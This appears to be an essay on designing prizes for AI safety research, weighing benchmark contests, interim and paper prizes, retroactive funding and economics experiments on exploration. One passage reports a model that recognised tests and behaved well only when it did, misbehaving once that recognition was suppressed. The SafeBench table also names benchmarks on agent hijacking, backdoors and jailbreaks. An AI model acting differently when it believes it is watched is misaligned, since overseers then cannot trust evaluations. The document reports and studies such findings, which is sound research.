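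SafeBench received nearly 100 entries. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, a panel considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it might be, and how easily people could evaluate the results. The prizes therefore depended on the panel's judgment, although every winner produced a way to measure safety.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
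|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether attackers can hijack an agent through the data it reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How vulnerable models are to various ways of planting a hidden trigger |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images |
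| Poser | $20,000 | Whether researchers can pick out the deceptive model in each of 324 pairs from its internals alone |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can find and correct errors in biology laboratory protocols |

Of the winners, Poser comes closest to conceptual safety research. It turns the worry that a model might only pretend to share its trainers' aims into a test with known answers. Six of the other winners concern hacking, biology or attacks on models. The first prizes rewarded large datasets, relevance to current safety problems and suitability for the most advanced models. These criteria favour problems that people already know how to test.

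A benchmark can be good at measuring models and still be a bad target for a prize. Cybench helps governments and developers find out how well a model can hack before its release, but an entrant who raised a model's Cybench score would make that model more dangerous.

By the April 2025 award, Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes had already used Cybench on leading models. This early use doesn't show whether the winning benchmarks were still useful in 2026. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that models soon reach the top of many capability benchmarks, which then stop being useful for tracking progress. AgentDojo's designers prepared for change by making it possible to add new tasks and attacks.

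The prize may not have caused much of this work. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, AgentDojo's makers released it and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. That was before the contest's deadline, so for them the prize may have been more like a recognition prize.

SafeBench is also weak evidence that measurable targets help outsiders contribute. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes how Zhang, a law student, helped create Cybench, but Zhang worked with computer science students and had guidance from three Stanford professors. Designing a benchmark is a research project. Gray Swan's Arena is a better example, because the lawyer from Melbourne only had to make the models fail.

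### A bill that would require measurable targets

The AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would put far more money behind measurable targets. It would give the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, a year from enactment to set up a prize programme. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), says the prizes are for "specific and measurable challenges" in areas such as health, energy, national security and explainability, or how well people can understand why an AI system gave a particular answer. The full text, U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), adds safety, robustness and interpretability in the last of its 16 categories.

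For each challenge, NSF would have to publish a problem statement, clear targets, success metrics and a procedure for validating results. Each winner would receive at least $1 million in cash, or at least $10 million in a required contest on cancer.

Robustness fits these rules easily. NSF could ask for a model that complies with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a hidden test set. For interpretability, it could plant goals in a group of models and pay whoever finds the most. For explainability, it could test whether people who have read a model's explanations predict its next answers better than people who haven't. NSF would have no success metric to publish for ELK, so at most a precise conjecture about part of it would qualify. The bill also requires goals to be "ambitious but achievable", and NSF would struggle to show that ELK is achievable.

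The bill would let NSF run contests in several stages and reward work that advances a challenge without solving it. But the minimum prize is $1 million, four times SafeBench's entire budget, which makes small awards difficult. Individual winners would have to be US citizens or permanent residents, which would probably exclude the lawyer from Melbourne, and companies would need their main place of business in the United States.

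Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and the Senate on 9 February 2026. At the start of September, the House version was still with the House science committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). As of June, the American Institute of Physics's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the Senate version after its introduction. An earlier version did not become law in the previous Congress, and this one will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027.

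### When no measure tracks safety

When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action. Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues cite this as a success for practical interpretability. But the model would have earned full marks in a prize competition scored on the original tests.

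Even the 8% is open to some doubt, because the subtracted pattern might have included concepts related to misalignment, and removing them might have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they think it is important to check.

They advise researchers to change a proxy task as soon as it stops tracking the goal. A prize sponsor has less freedom, because changing the rules halfway through a contest would be unfair to people who have already worked toward the old target. The sponsor of a multi-year contest therefore needs much more confidence in the measure than a research team that can replace it next week.

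That confidence is hard to justify for alignment. Anthropic says its own measures focus on "relatively surface-level properties". It asks, for example, what would make people comfortable releasing a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory. Its researchers admit that many such questions are vague or ill-defined, but they think decisions about releasing future models may depend on them.

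Defenders of measurable targets reasonably reply that researchers can often study such a question by hiding an answer they already know. Anthropic's researchers cite an experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 under the supervision of GPT-2, a much weaker model, and then scored GPT-4 against correct answers they had withheld. The set-up resembles the vault, with GPT-2 in the role of the fallible trainers. The score shows whether GPT-4 learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes or to do better than its supervisor.

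A contest could use this set-up now, but as with the staged thefts, someone had to come up with it first, by seeing that a weak model supervising a strong one could stand in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score prize couldn't have paid for that idea, because there was nothing to score yet. SafeBench went further than most contests by paying people to devise the tests, but every entrant had to submit a benchmark. It could therefore reward Poser, but not the work that first described how a model might pretend to be aligned.

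## The case that better prize design can reward partial and conceptual progress

Most contests pay once, at the end, for meeting a target that the sponsor set in advance. Some people blame these rules for the bias toward scoreable work and think different rules could remove it. Sponsors have already tried a few alternatives, such as paying for useful steps or for papers whose methods score badly. Other people propose waiting several years and then paying for whatever turned out to matter.

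### Paying for steps along the way

The entrant who compared two $50,000 contests expected $5,000 on average from lowering failure rates and $250 from ELK. Suppose the ELK sponsor adds an interim prize of $20,000 for partial progress, and the entrant has a 30% chance of winning it:

- Interim prize: 30% × $20,000 = $6,000
- Full solution: $250
- Total: $6,250

The interim prize makes ELK the better choice without the sponsor having to raise the final prize to $1 million. It helps even more if the entrant dislikes risk. If the benefit of money grows with the square root of the amount, working on ELK becomes almost twice as attractive as working on failure rates.

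This assumes that judges can recognise partial progress. If the entrant has a 30% chance of making partial progress but the judges recognise only half of it, the expected total falls to $3,250, and work on failure rates again pays more. The judges have to recognise about four-fifths of it for ELK to pay more. The interim prize accounts for $6,000 of the $6,250, so the entrant has good reason to aim at whatever the judges count as progress, even if it leads nowhere.

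The Vesuvius Challenge relies heavily on interim prizes. Its entrants try to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Mount Vesuvius turned to charcoal almost 2,000 years ago. Nobody can safely unroll them, so entrants trace a sheet of papyrus through X-ray scans, flatten it on a screen and train a model to pick out the ink. In 2023 the organisers offered $700,000 to the first team to recover four passages of 140 characters each by the end of the year, and another $300,000 for milestones. According to To Vima's *the worlds smartest young minds just cracked a 2000 year old mystery*, co-founder Nat Friedman wanted to combine competition with cooperation, and the milestone prizes gave people a reason to share their progress and code.

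A forum post, *metascience of the vesuvius challenge*, explains why one large prize would have worked less well. Only one team can win it, so each team gains by keeping its discoveries secret, and other teams waste time making the same discoveries. The post argues that this would slow progress even if the average winnings stayed the same.

The awards on the Vesuvius Challenge's list roughly follow the stages of the work. In 2023, the organisers paid $100,000 in July for detecting ink on fragments, $12,000 in September for applying the ink-detection models to the scrolls, and $60,000 in October for the first letters and related work. Luke Farritor spent winnings from the First Letters prize on the computers that trained a model for the grand prize, which Farritor and two teammates won that December. A larger grand prize might have offered the same average winnings, but *metascience of the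 vesuvius challenge* points out that it is much harder to buy computers with money one only might win.

The awards from 2026 show how entrants build on one another's work. In August, Domenico Russo won $1,000, mainly for comparing 14 published ink-detection models. Russo won $5,000 in September for a new model and another $5,000 in October for an updated version, which most entries for that year's First Letters prizes were using by then. In November, three entries won $50,000 each for finding writing in scrolls where none had been read before. Without the smaller awards, Russo would have had good reason to keep the model private and try for the $50,000. Even so, Russo received $11,000 for work that could help somebody else win several times as much.

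Some awards have paid for failures. One contributor received $1,000 in July 2026 for software fixes and an analysis with a negative result. In August, two people shared $1,000 for trying the whole First Letters procedure on a single scroll and publishing their images, commands, failures and costs. Delaney recommends paying for partial results and "promising failures", provided the researchers share them. This would suit ELK, where explaining why an idea failed can save other people months.

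Interim prizes can also attract small, safe work. Of the 33 awards in October 2026, 26 were for $500 or less, many of them for repairs such as making a program run on Windows. About half of that month's $40,750 went to a single award for unwrapping scrolls on a computer. But a sponsor who judged progress by the number of awards would think the month had gone well, whether or not anyone could read more of the scrolls.

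Steady progress on intermediate steps doesn't guarantee the final result, either. From March to December 2024, the organisers paid $280,500 in open-source prizes to raise the chance of reading 90% of four scrolls that year, but their list of prizes includes none awarded for reaching that goal.

Tracing the papyrus through the scans was slow and tedious, so the organisers hired three people to do it full-time instead of offering prizes, and published the results. They could not judge the quality of a traced sheet until someone had a working ink detector, and paying by quantity would have encouraged careless work. The job also took a long time to learn, and a prize can't guarantee that a learner gets paid. ELK may be at a similar stage. If nobody can yet tell good partial progress from bad, salaries may work better than interim prizes.

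The contest also followed two decades of work on the problem. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, and colleagues had spent those years making the first scans, building software and proving that ink would show up in the scans, with money from universities and the National Science Foundation. By 2023 the goal was clear and people had reason to think they could reach it. Conceptual safety research is more like the work that came before the prize.

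### Separate money for scores and papers

Organizers can also keep the leaderboard and pay for ideas from a separate fund, as the White-Box Estimation Challenge did in 2026. The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, has done this since 2024. It tests reasoning instead of safety, but it has run long enough to show what kind of work each fund attracts.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and the official score comes from a hidden test set.

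In 2024 the ARC Prize sponsors offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the hidden puzzles, $50,000 for the best scores and $75,000 for papers with new ideas, regardless of their scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody claimed the $600,000, which left more money for papers than for scores. MindsAI had the best score, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it chose not to publish its code. The first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%.

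MindsAI pioneered test-time training for these puzzles, briefly retraining a model on the examples in each new puzzle. It kept its 2024 version private, but other teams invented their own, including the winners of the first prize for scores and the second prize for papers, who both published theirs. By 2026, ARC Prize required entrants to publish their solutions before receiving an official score on the hidden puzzles, so they could no longer wait to see how well they had done before deciding whether to share.

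The separate prize for papers made the biggest difference in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists a first prize of $50,000 for a paper and $25,000 for a score. The winning paper, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes a very small network, with 7 million parameters, that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved about 8% of ARC-AGI-2, a third of the top score. The third-placed paper describes an even smaller network, with no prior training, that learns from a single puzzle and solved 4%. A score prize would have paid little or nothing for either idea. The top-scoring team, by contrast, had extended the 2024 winner's system and trained it on many artificial puzzles.

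Lotfi and colleagues worry that a rough new idea loses to a polished old one. A paper prize can keep people working on such an idea for another year. In 2026, a small network trained from scratch solved 35.69% of the puzzles behind the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That was a big improvement for this kind of method but far below the best entries.

Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 had become mostly an engineering problem, while doing it efficiently still needed new ideas. The prize money that year favoured engineering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a third set made up of interactive games, announced $2 million in prizes. It also guaranteed the grand prize to the best team on ARC-AGI-2, because the contest was using that set for the last time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* listed a first prize of $425,000 for a score. The first prize for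 a paper was still $50,000, though other outstanding papers could share up to $375,000.

The results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and shared a bonus of $150,000. Yi-Chia Chen had the top score and won roughly $450,000 for scores and papers combined. If the sponsors paid the first prize set in their rules, nearly all of that amount was for the score. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

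| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Best prize-winning score | 53.5% | 24.03% | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Papers per 100 teams | 3.3 | 6.2 | 8.4 |

The number of papers per team rose each year, so the larger score prizes of 2026 didn't displace papers. But the money for papers had also grown, and the count doesn't measure how many contained a good idea.

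The two kinds of winner are quite different. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several AI agents write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and another inspects and revises their answers. The system also depends on compressing a very large model to fit limited hardware, speeding up its output and training it on records of its own attempts. Frieder concludes that the result came from many such choices rather than any single component. The main idea of the winning 2026 paper, by Fox and co-authors, is simply to give a model a complete history of what it has seen and done and let it search that history with code.

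Some of the rise in scores probably came from outside the contest. In June 2026 the sponsors paid interim prizes totalling $37,500 to the three leading open-source entries on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, which later won the contest as well, credited better base models and the use of images, and had found that hand-made tools made its system worse. The interim prizes went to the highest scores at the halfway point, so they encouraged teams to share code early but gave them no extra reason to try ideas that scored badly at first.

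The paper prize also became more closely tied to the score. In 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Paper Prize*, every paper had to come with working code for one of the contests. Judges marked papers from 0 to 5 in six equally weighted categories. These included novelty and how well the paper explained why its method worked, but also the method's accuracy on the leaderboard and how much the paper helped anyone reach 85%. A paper needed more than 4.5 to qualify for the $375,000 pool. If that threshold applied to the average mark, even a paper with full marks in the other five categories needed more than 2 for accuracy.

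Both purses also pay for work on the same puzzles, so the second can change how people approach a problem but does little to change which problem they choose. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded start-ups had shifted priorities to ARC-AGI that year. A sponsor who wants progress on these puzzles would count that as a success, but it is also the kind of shift that critics fear when a problem comes with a score. A safety sponsor who wanted papers about ELK would have to drop the requirement for a leaderboard entry, and the judges would then have much less evidence to judge by.

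### Paying for counterexamples

A well-designed prize for proving a mathematical conjecture also rewards disproving it, since the conjecture may be false. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, will pay for a proof that P equals NP or a proof that it doesn't. For some of its other problems, it can pay a smaller sum for a counterexample that leaves a revised version of the question open.

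A safety sponsor could publish a proposed solution and pay $5,000 to anyone who finds a case in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center also used counterexamples in its contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). If the sponsor published the ELK proposal to penalize complicated reporters, for example, someone could win the prize with a counterexample like the center's vault modeled atom by atom.

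Counterexamples are easier to judge than solutions, because judges only have to follow one case to accept a counterexample, but have to be confident that none exists to accept a solution to ELK. A prize for counterexamples would also reward people for learning why a problem is hard. Alice, the imaginary graduate in Wentworth's essay, might have had a counterexample to submit when she gave up on ELK.

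Red-teaming contests already pay for a similar kind of counterexample. Every successful attack in Gray Swan's Arena disproves the claim that a model's safeguards work, and the organisers can rerun it to check. Conceptual counterexamples are easier to dispute. Someone might agree that the complexity penalty fails for an AI that reasons about the world in terms of atoms, but doubt that anyone will build one. The sponsor therefore has to decide in advance whether a counterexample must be realistic or only possible.

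People could also exploit the rule. An entrant could submit a weak proposal so that a friend could be paid for breaking it, which is a reason to pay only for counterexamples to proposals the judges have chosen. Or an entrant whose proposal was broken might add an exception for atoms, and the sponsor would have to pay again for an almost identical counterexample with molecules.

The sponsor also has to reserve some prize money for new proposals. An entrant with a 20% chance of finding a $5,000 counterexample can expect to win $1,000 on average, four times as much as an entrant with a 0.5% chance of winning $50,000 for solving ELK. If the sponsor pays only for breaking proposals, people may stop writing them.

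### Deciding years later

Judges may recognise an idea's value more easily once they have seen what came of it. In retroactive funding, a sponsor pays people whose finished work has proved useful. In an impact purchase, a buyer pays for a share of the credit for the good a finished project has done. The Optimism Collective, which runs a blockchain network, has funded open-source software retroactively since 2021, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried a small impact purchase in 2015. Such awards resemble recognition prizes, but they can affect what people work on if the sponsor promises the money in advance.

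A commenter on Delaney's post proposed a much larger version, a "Rolling Hindsight prize" for making things go well. It would cover work done from 2027 to 2036. Juries would judge each year's work annually for the following ten years, so they would judge the work of 2027 every year from 2028 to 2037. Each time, the jury would award $10 million to whoever had contributed most, or split it between several projects. This adds up to 100 awards and $1 billion. Payments would peak in 2037, with ten awards, and end in 2046.

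Under this plan, an idea that looked useless in 2028 could still win in 2037. Later juries could also ignore ideas that earlier ones had overrated. A jury would probably have rated early work on sparse autoencoders higher in 2024 than in 2026, after Google DeepMind's team had given the method a lower priority. Ten years might still be too short for some ideas, such as backpropagation, which took 16 years to become popular.

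Researchers need income while they wait for a prize. Suppose, for simplicity, that a jury is certain to award a student $100,000 in ten years. If the sponsor's investments grow by 10% a year, it has to set aside about $38,600 today. If the student can borrow only at 25% a year, the promise is worth about $10,700 to the student today. Giving the student the $38,600 now would cost the sponsor the same and be worth more than three times as much to the student.

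With the two rates reversed, the sponsor sets aside $10,700 for a promise that the researcher values at $38,600, so paying later makes sense. Delaney thinks that paying later could more than double the value of a sponsor's money if its investments do very well, and that advanced AI might help with judging by then. But another commenter objected that the sponsor gains only if it expects higher returns than the researcher does. If both can double their money in a year, £1 million today is worth the same to the researcher as £2 million next year.

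A researcher could sell an investor a share of any future award. The researcher would get cash now, and the investor would lose money if no jury ever chose the work. But the investor would have to guess which research a jury will admire in 2037, and might well prefer work with a clear score, so the bias toward measurable results could return even though the final juries don't use scores. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants for people who can't afford to wait, but the funder would again have to choose whom to support before seeing any results.

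Researchers also have to trust that the prize will be paid. The FTX Future Fund, which had suggested the prize for explaining GoogLeNet, closed in November 2022 after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Delaney advises sponsors to place the money with a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Sponsors also need to choose juries carefully. The commenter who proposed the rolling prize thought that nearly everything depended on picking the jurors and getting them to describe what they would count as making things go well. This would be especially hard in safety, where the best result may be a disaster that never happens. A jury can't easily tell who prevented it or whether it would have happened otherwise.

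### A billion-dollar prize for solving alignment

A sponsor could also spend the $1 billion on a single prize for solving alignment, an option Delaney considers. A diverse panel would award it only if it was highly certain of the solution. The prize would attract a lot of attention, and even someone with a one-in-a-million chance of winning would have an expected payout of $1,000.

Such a panel would rarely pay for a false solution, but it might miss a real one. Suppose it has ten members who judge independently, and each would recognise a correct solution 80% of the time. If all ten have to agree, they will award the prize for a correct solution only 11% of the time. If eight votes are enough, this rises to 68%. If each member would also accept a wrong solution 20% of the time, the chance that at least eight do so is less than one in 10,000.

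These figures depend on the members making different mistakes. If they all trained in the same few places and share a false assumption, ten votes may be little more reliable than one. A diverse group is less likely to have this problem, but members who disagree about what alignment means may never give anything eight votes.

Delaney's own objection to the single prize was that it leaves incremental progress unrewarded. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a different group finds each one. If the group with the last step takes the whole prize, the other nine get nothing, so each has a reason to hide its results until it can complete the solution alone. The sponsor could require the winner to share the money, but would then have to work out how much each step contributed.

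Interim prizes let the sponsor pay each group when it publishes. The Vesuvius Challenge initially planned to spend 30% of its first $1 million this way, on a problem where everyone knew what the last step would look like. Delaney's reasoning would support spending a much larger share on the earlier steps in alignment, because nobody knows what the last step there will look like.

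## Do rewards push researchers toward smaller and safer steps?

Critics of prizes for measured results expect them to make people take fewer risks, while people who want to redesign prizes expect different rules to make entrants bolder. Economists have tested parts of both ideas, though no direct test on AI safety researchers is known. They have studied how large a step people try, where they search and who takes part. A prize can affect each of these differently. For example, it might draw in newcomers while narrowing what everyone works on.

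### Paying for early results

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a lemonade stand in a 20-period computer game. In each period, the player chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, with more than 6 million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else.

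The recipe worked fairly well, but the best place to sell was the school. Players who moved there also had to make large changes to at least two other things just to match their old profit, so early attempts often went badly. Players who stayed in the business district and adjusted the sugar were hill-climbing, and could gain only a little.

The players differed only in how they earned money. A hundred francs, the game's currency, were worth one dollar.

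| Scheme | What the player earned | Share selling at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a period | 60% |
| Pay for performance | Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Exploration | Half the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| Exploration with a threat of dismissal | The same, but the game ended after ten periods if profits so far were under 800 francs | 45% |
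| Exploration with a threat and a pay-off | The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone dismissed | 65% |

In the first ten periods, players who were paid for performance, with a share of profits from the start, sold outside the business district only about half the time. Players under the exploration scheme did so 82% of the time. Failure didn't reduce players' pay under a fixed wage either, but they had little reason to search carefully. Only 55% of them kept proper records of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the exploration scheme. The gap between the fixed wage and pay for performance may be due to chance, but the exploration scheme clearly did better than either.

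The exploration group also earned money for measured results, so paying for a score doesn't by itself make people timid. The timing of the payment mattered more. Most score prizes pay only for the final entry, so an entrant in a six-month contest can fail for the first three months without losing anything. In this respect, score prizes are closer to the exploration scheme than to pay for performance. A prize for the highest score at the halfway point, like the one on ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026, gives entrants more to lose by failing early.

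An entrant living on savings faces something more like the threat of dismissal, because without an early success the money runs out. The 250 francs for dismissed players resembles the Vesuvius Challenge's small awards for documented failures, which reduce the loss from trying something that might not work.

The game lasted about an hour and each scheme had between 46 and 78 players, who earned far less than a researcher can win or lose in a contest. Profits in the game also measured success perfectly. Players never had to choose between scored and unscored work, so the experiment can't show whether a prize would draw a theorist away from ELK. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

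*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) offers similar evidence from two groups of working life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, supported one group for long periods, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The other group held grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, which had shorter review cycles and expected results that the scientists had described in advance. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists in the other group, and moved more into new topics.

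However, the institute chose its scientists, and it may have recognised promise that wasn't evident from their earlier publications. The comparison adjusts for past achievements but can't rule this out. The institute also offered time, freedom and tolerance of failure together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The study gives funders a reason to lengthen their grants, but both groups had grants, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds a prize.

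### One large prize or ten smaller ones

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, found that a winner-takes-all prize encouraged bold work in a real software contest, even though it looks like the riskiest arrangement for an entrant. They ran the contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a large biotechnology company. Entrants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories in Mexico get access to good medical equipment.

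The researchers randomly divided 184 people, who had signed up alone or in teams, between two contests, each with $15,000 in prizes. In one, the best entry won the full amount. In the other, the top four won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each. Six industry experts judged the entries without comparing them across the two contests.

About a third of the individuals and teams in each contest submitted something. Entries in the winner-takes-all contest ranked almost 25% higher for novelty, which was one of five equally weighted criteria. They also ranked higher overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most entrants, including the winner of the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

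A simple calculation shows why a single prize might favour novelty. Suppose an entrant has a safe idea that is certain to finish third, and a bold idea with a 10% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of winning nothing:

| | Safe idea | Bold idea |
|---|---|---|
| One prize | $0 | 10% × $15,000 = $1,500 |
| Ten prizes | $1,500 | 10% × $6,000 = $600 |

When a contest has only one prize, finishing third earns no more than finishing last, so an entrant who has already given up a weekend may as well try a risky idea. This is consistent with the earlier point that people who dislike risk avoid ELK, because that point concerns the decision to enter. Someone who would have to spend six unpaid months on a contest has a lot to lose and may choose not to enter.

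The experiment can't show how prizes affect that earlier decision, because people signed up before they knew how the prizes worked. The judges also ranked only 42 entries, so a few different entries would be fairly likely to change the result for novelty. Even so, the experiment gives sponsors a reason to be cautious about replacing one large prize with many small ones.

The judges in the Thermo Fisher contest could also see and reward novelty, which does not count toward a leaderboard score. When only the top score wins a prize, entrants still have a reason to take risks, but only on ideas that might raise their score.

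### Rivals and feedback

Entrants in a score prize usually learn how they are doing along the way. Gross (2017), in *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, studied this in 4,294 contests in which companies paid for a new logo. Designers could submit several versions, and the company could rate them before the contest ended. Ratings improved later designs but reduced the number of people who took part. A designer who learns that a rival is far ahead has less reason to continue.

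In *Creativity under Fire* (2020), Gross returned to logo contests and measured how much each new design differed from the designer's earlier ones. Designers facing some strong competition were more likely to try an original idea instead of adjusting an old one. When competition became very heavy, they tended to stop submitting.

Hill-climbing is therefore probably most common when an entrant is far ahead. A leaderboard with two or three strong rivals may produce bolder work than one with a single dominant team. But in a contest with thousands of teams, such as the 2026 ARC Prize, many must have almost no chance of winning. The logo studies suggest that people in that position are more likely to give up than to try something original.

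Conceptual safety research takes longer to produce and to judge than a logo, which a designer can make in an afternoon and a company can know it likes within seconds. A theorist who gets a low rating on an ELK proposal may not know whether the proposal is bad or the judge has misunderstood it. Feedback could therefore push researchers toward what the judges already believe.

### How a decent option can stop a search

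The studies discussed so far look at how people work on a problem they already have, while the streetlight effect concerns which problem they choose. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can arise even when everybody is rational and all the information is true.

In their model, a group of people chooses among projects of unknown value. One example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worthless, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. People choose one after another. After everyone has chosen, they all learn what the chosen projects were worth, then choose again. Several people can pick the same project, and each of them gets its full value.

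If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people spread out and try one project each. On average, a project is worth 3.6:

70% × 0 + 10% × 6 + 20% × 15 = 3.6

In the second round, everyone moves to the best project they have found. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five is worth 15, and the best one is worth about 11.0 on average. Each person therefore expects 14.6 over the two rounds.

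Now suppose someone publishes data showing that one project is worth 6. A person who picks it twice gets 12. A person who tries an unknown project first expects 3.6 in the first round. In the second round, that person has a 20% chance of having found a project worth 15, and otherwise goes back to the one worth 6:

3.6 + (20% × 15) + (80% × 6) = 11.4

Since 12 is more than 11.4, all five people choose the known project. Nobody searches for a better one, so nobody finds a project worth 15. Each ends up with 12, less than the 14.6 they could expect without the data.

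Most of the benefit of searching goes to other people. The searcher loses 0.6 on average, while the other four gain an average of 1.8 each, or 7.2 in total, because they can switch to the better project if the search succeeds. Each person would therefore prefer that someone else search.

Data about a middling project stop people from searching for a better one. Data about a worthless project do much less harm, because people avoid it and search the other four, which gives them a 59% chance of finding a project worth 15. If the data are about a project worth 15, people can choose it immediately.

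A prize can keep people on a project they would otherwise have left. Suppose middling projects are worth 5 instead of 6. Someone who stays with the known project gets 10, while someone who searches first expects 10.5, so at least one person has a reason to search. If a sponsor then adds a reward worth 1 per round for everyone working on the known project, staying is worth 12 and searching only 11.3, so the reward ends the search for a better project.

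This would support the critics if everyone who works on a problem could share a cash prize, but usually they can't. Hoelzemann and colleagues also consider projects that become worthless to anyone who arrives after a certain number of others. If three people can benefit from the project worth 6, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the chance of finding one worth 15 rises from zero to 36%. If only one person can benefit, the data no longer reduce the search at all.

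A winner-takes-all prize therefore pushes some people away from a crowded problem. But many of the rewards for working on a popular problem are easy to share. Hundreds of people can publish papers about the same benchmark and use each other's code, which may matter more to a student than a small chance of winning $50,000.

The streetlight effect also requires good enough odds of finding a valuable project. In the original example, trying an unknown project loses the group 2.4 in the first round and gains the five people a total of 9 in the second, so the group benefits if someone tries it. If the chance of a project worth 15 fell from 20% to 5%, and the chance of a worthless one rose by the same amount, one search would lose 4.65 and gain only 2.25. Nobody in the group should then try an unknown project. Someone who thinks ELK is nearly hopeless can therefore accept this model and still welcome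 a prize that draws people to work on failure rates.

### Gems and genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in December 2024 on 180 people, mostly students, who played in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Diamonds were worth the most, and diamonds and rubies each made up a fifth of the gems. In some rounds, the players could see what one mountain held before they began.

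When players saw a ruby, the share of hidden mountains their group explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, seeing a ruby cut the chance of finding a diamond by 56%. Seeing a topaz made no clear difference. Because a ruby was a fairly good result, seeing one reduced total earnings by only about 5%. A sponsor who looked only at average results would hardly notice that people were missing most of the best discoveries.

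The model predicts that nobody would search after seeing a ruby. Some players did, although searching cost them money on average. Curiosity may explain this, and it is probably stronger in people who chose a research career than in students playing for about €15.

The researchers also limited how many players could earn money from the same mountain. With a limit of three, a visible ruby reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points, but the fall in discoveries was only weakly statistically significant. With a limit of one, the ruby had no clear effect on any outcome.

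They then looked for the same pattern in genetics. A scientist looking for the gene that causes a disease has more than 19,000 to choose from and can read about everyone else's attempts. In 1982, researchers linked Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. The link was only moderate, but it drew attention away from other genes, and scientists did not find the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had received about the same number of publications.

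A pattern in two diseases could easily be a coincidence, so the main analysis covers 3,864. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than where they had found only weak ones. On average, finding a moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years.

Scientists might simply have found middling genes for the harder diseases. Hoelzemann and colleagues accounted for this possibility by using the fact that a gene is cheaper to study if mice have it too. This affects which genes scientists study first but has little to do with how hard the disease is. The result held, though it was weaker for diseases on which more scientists were competing.

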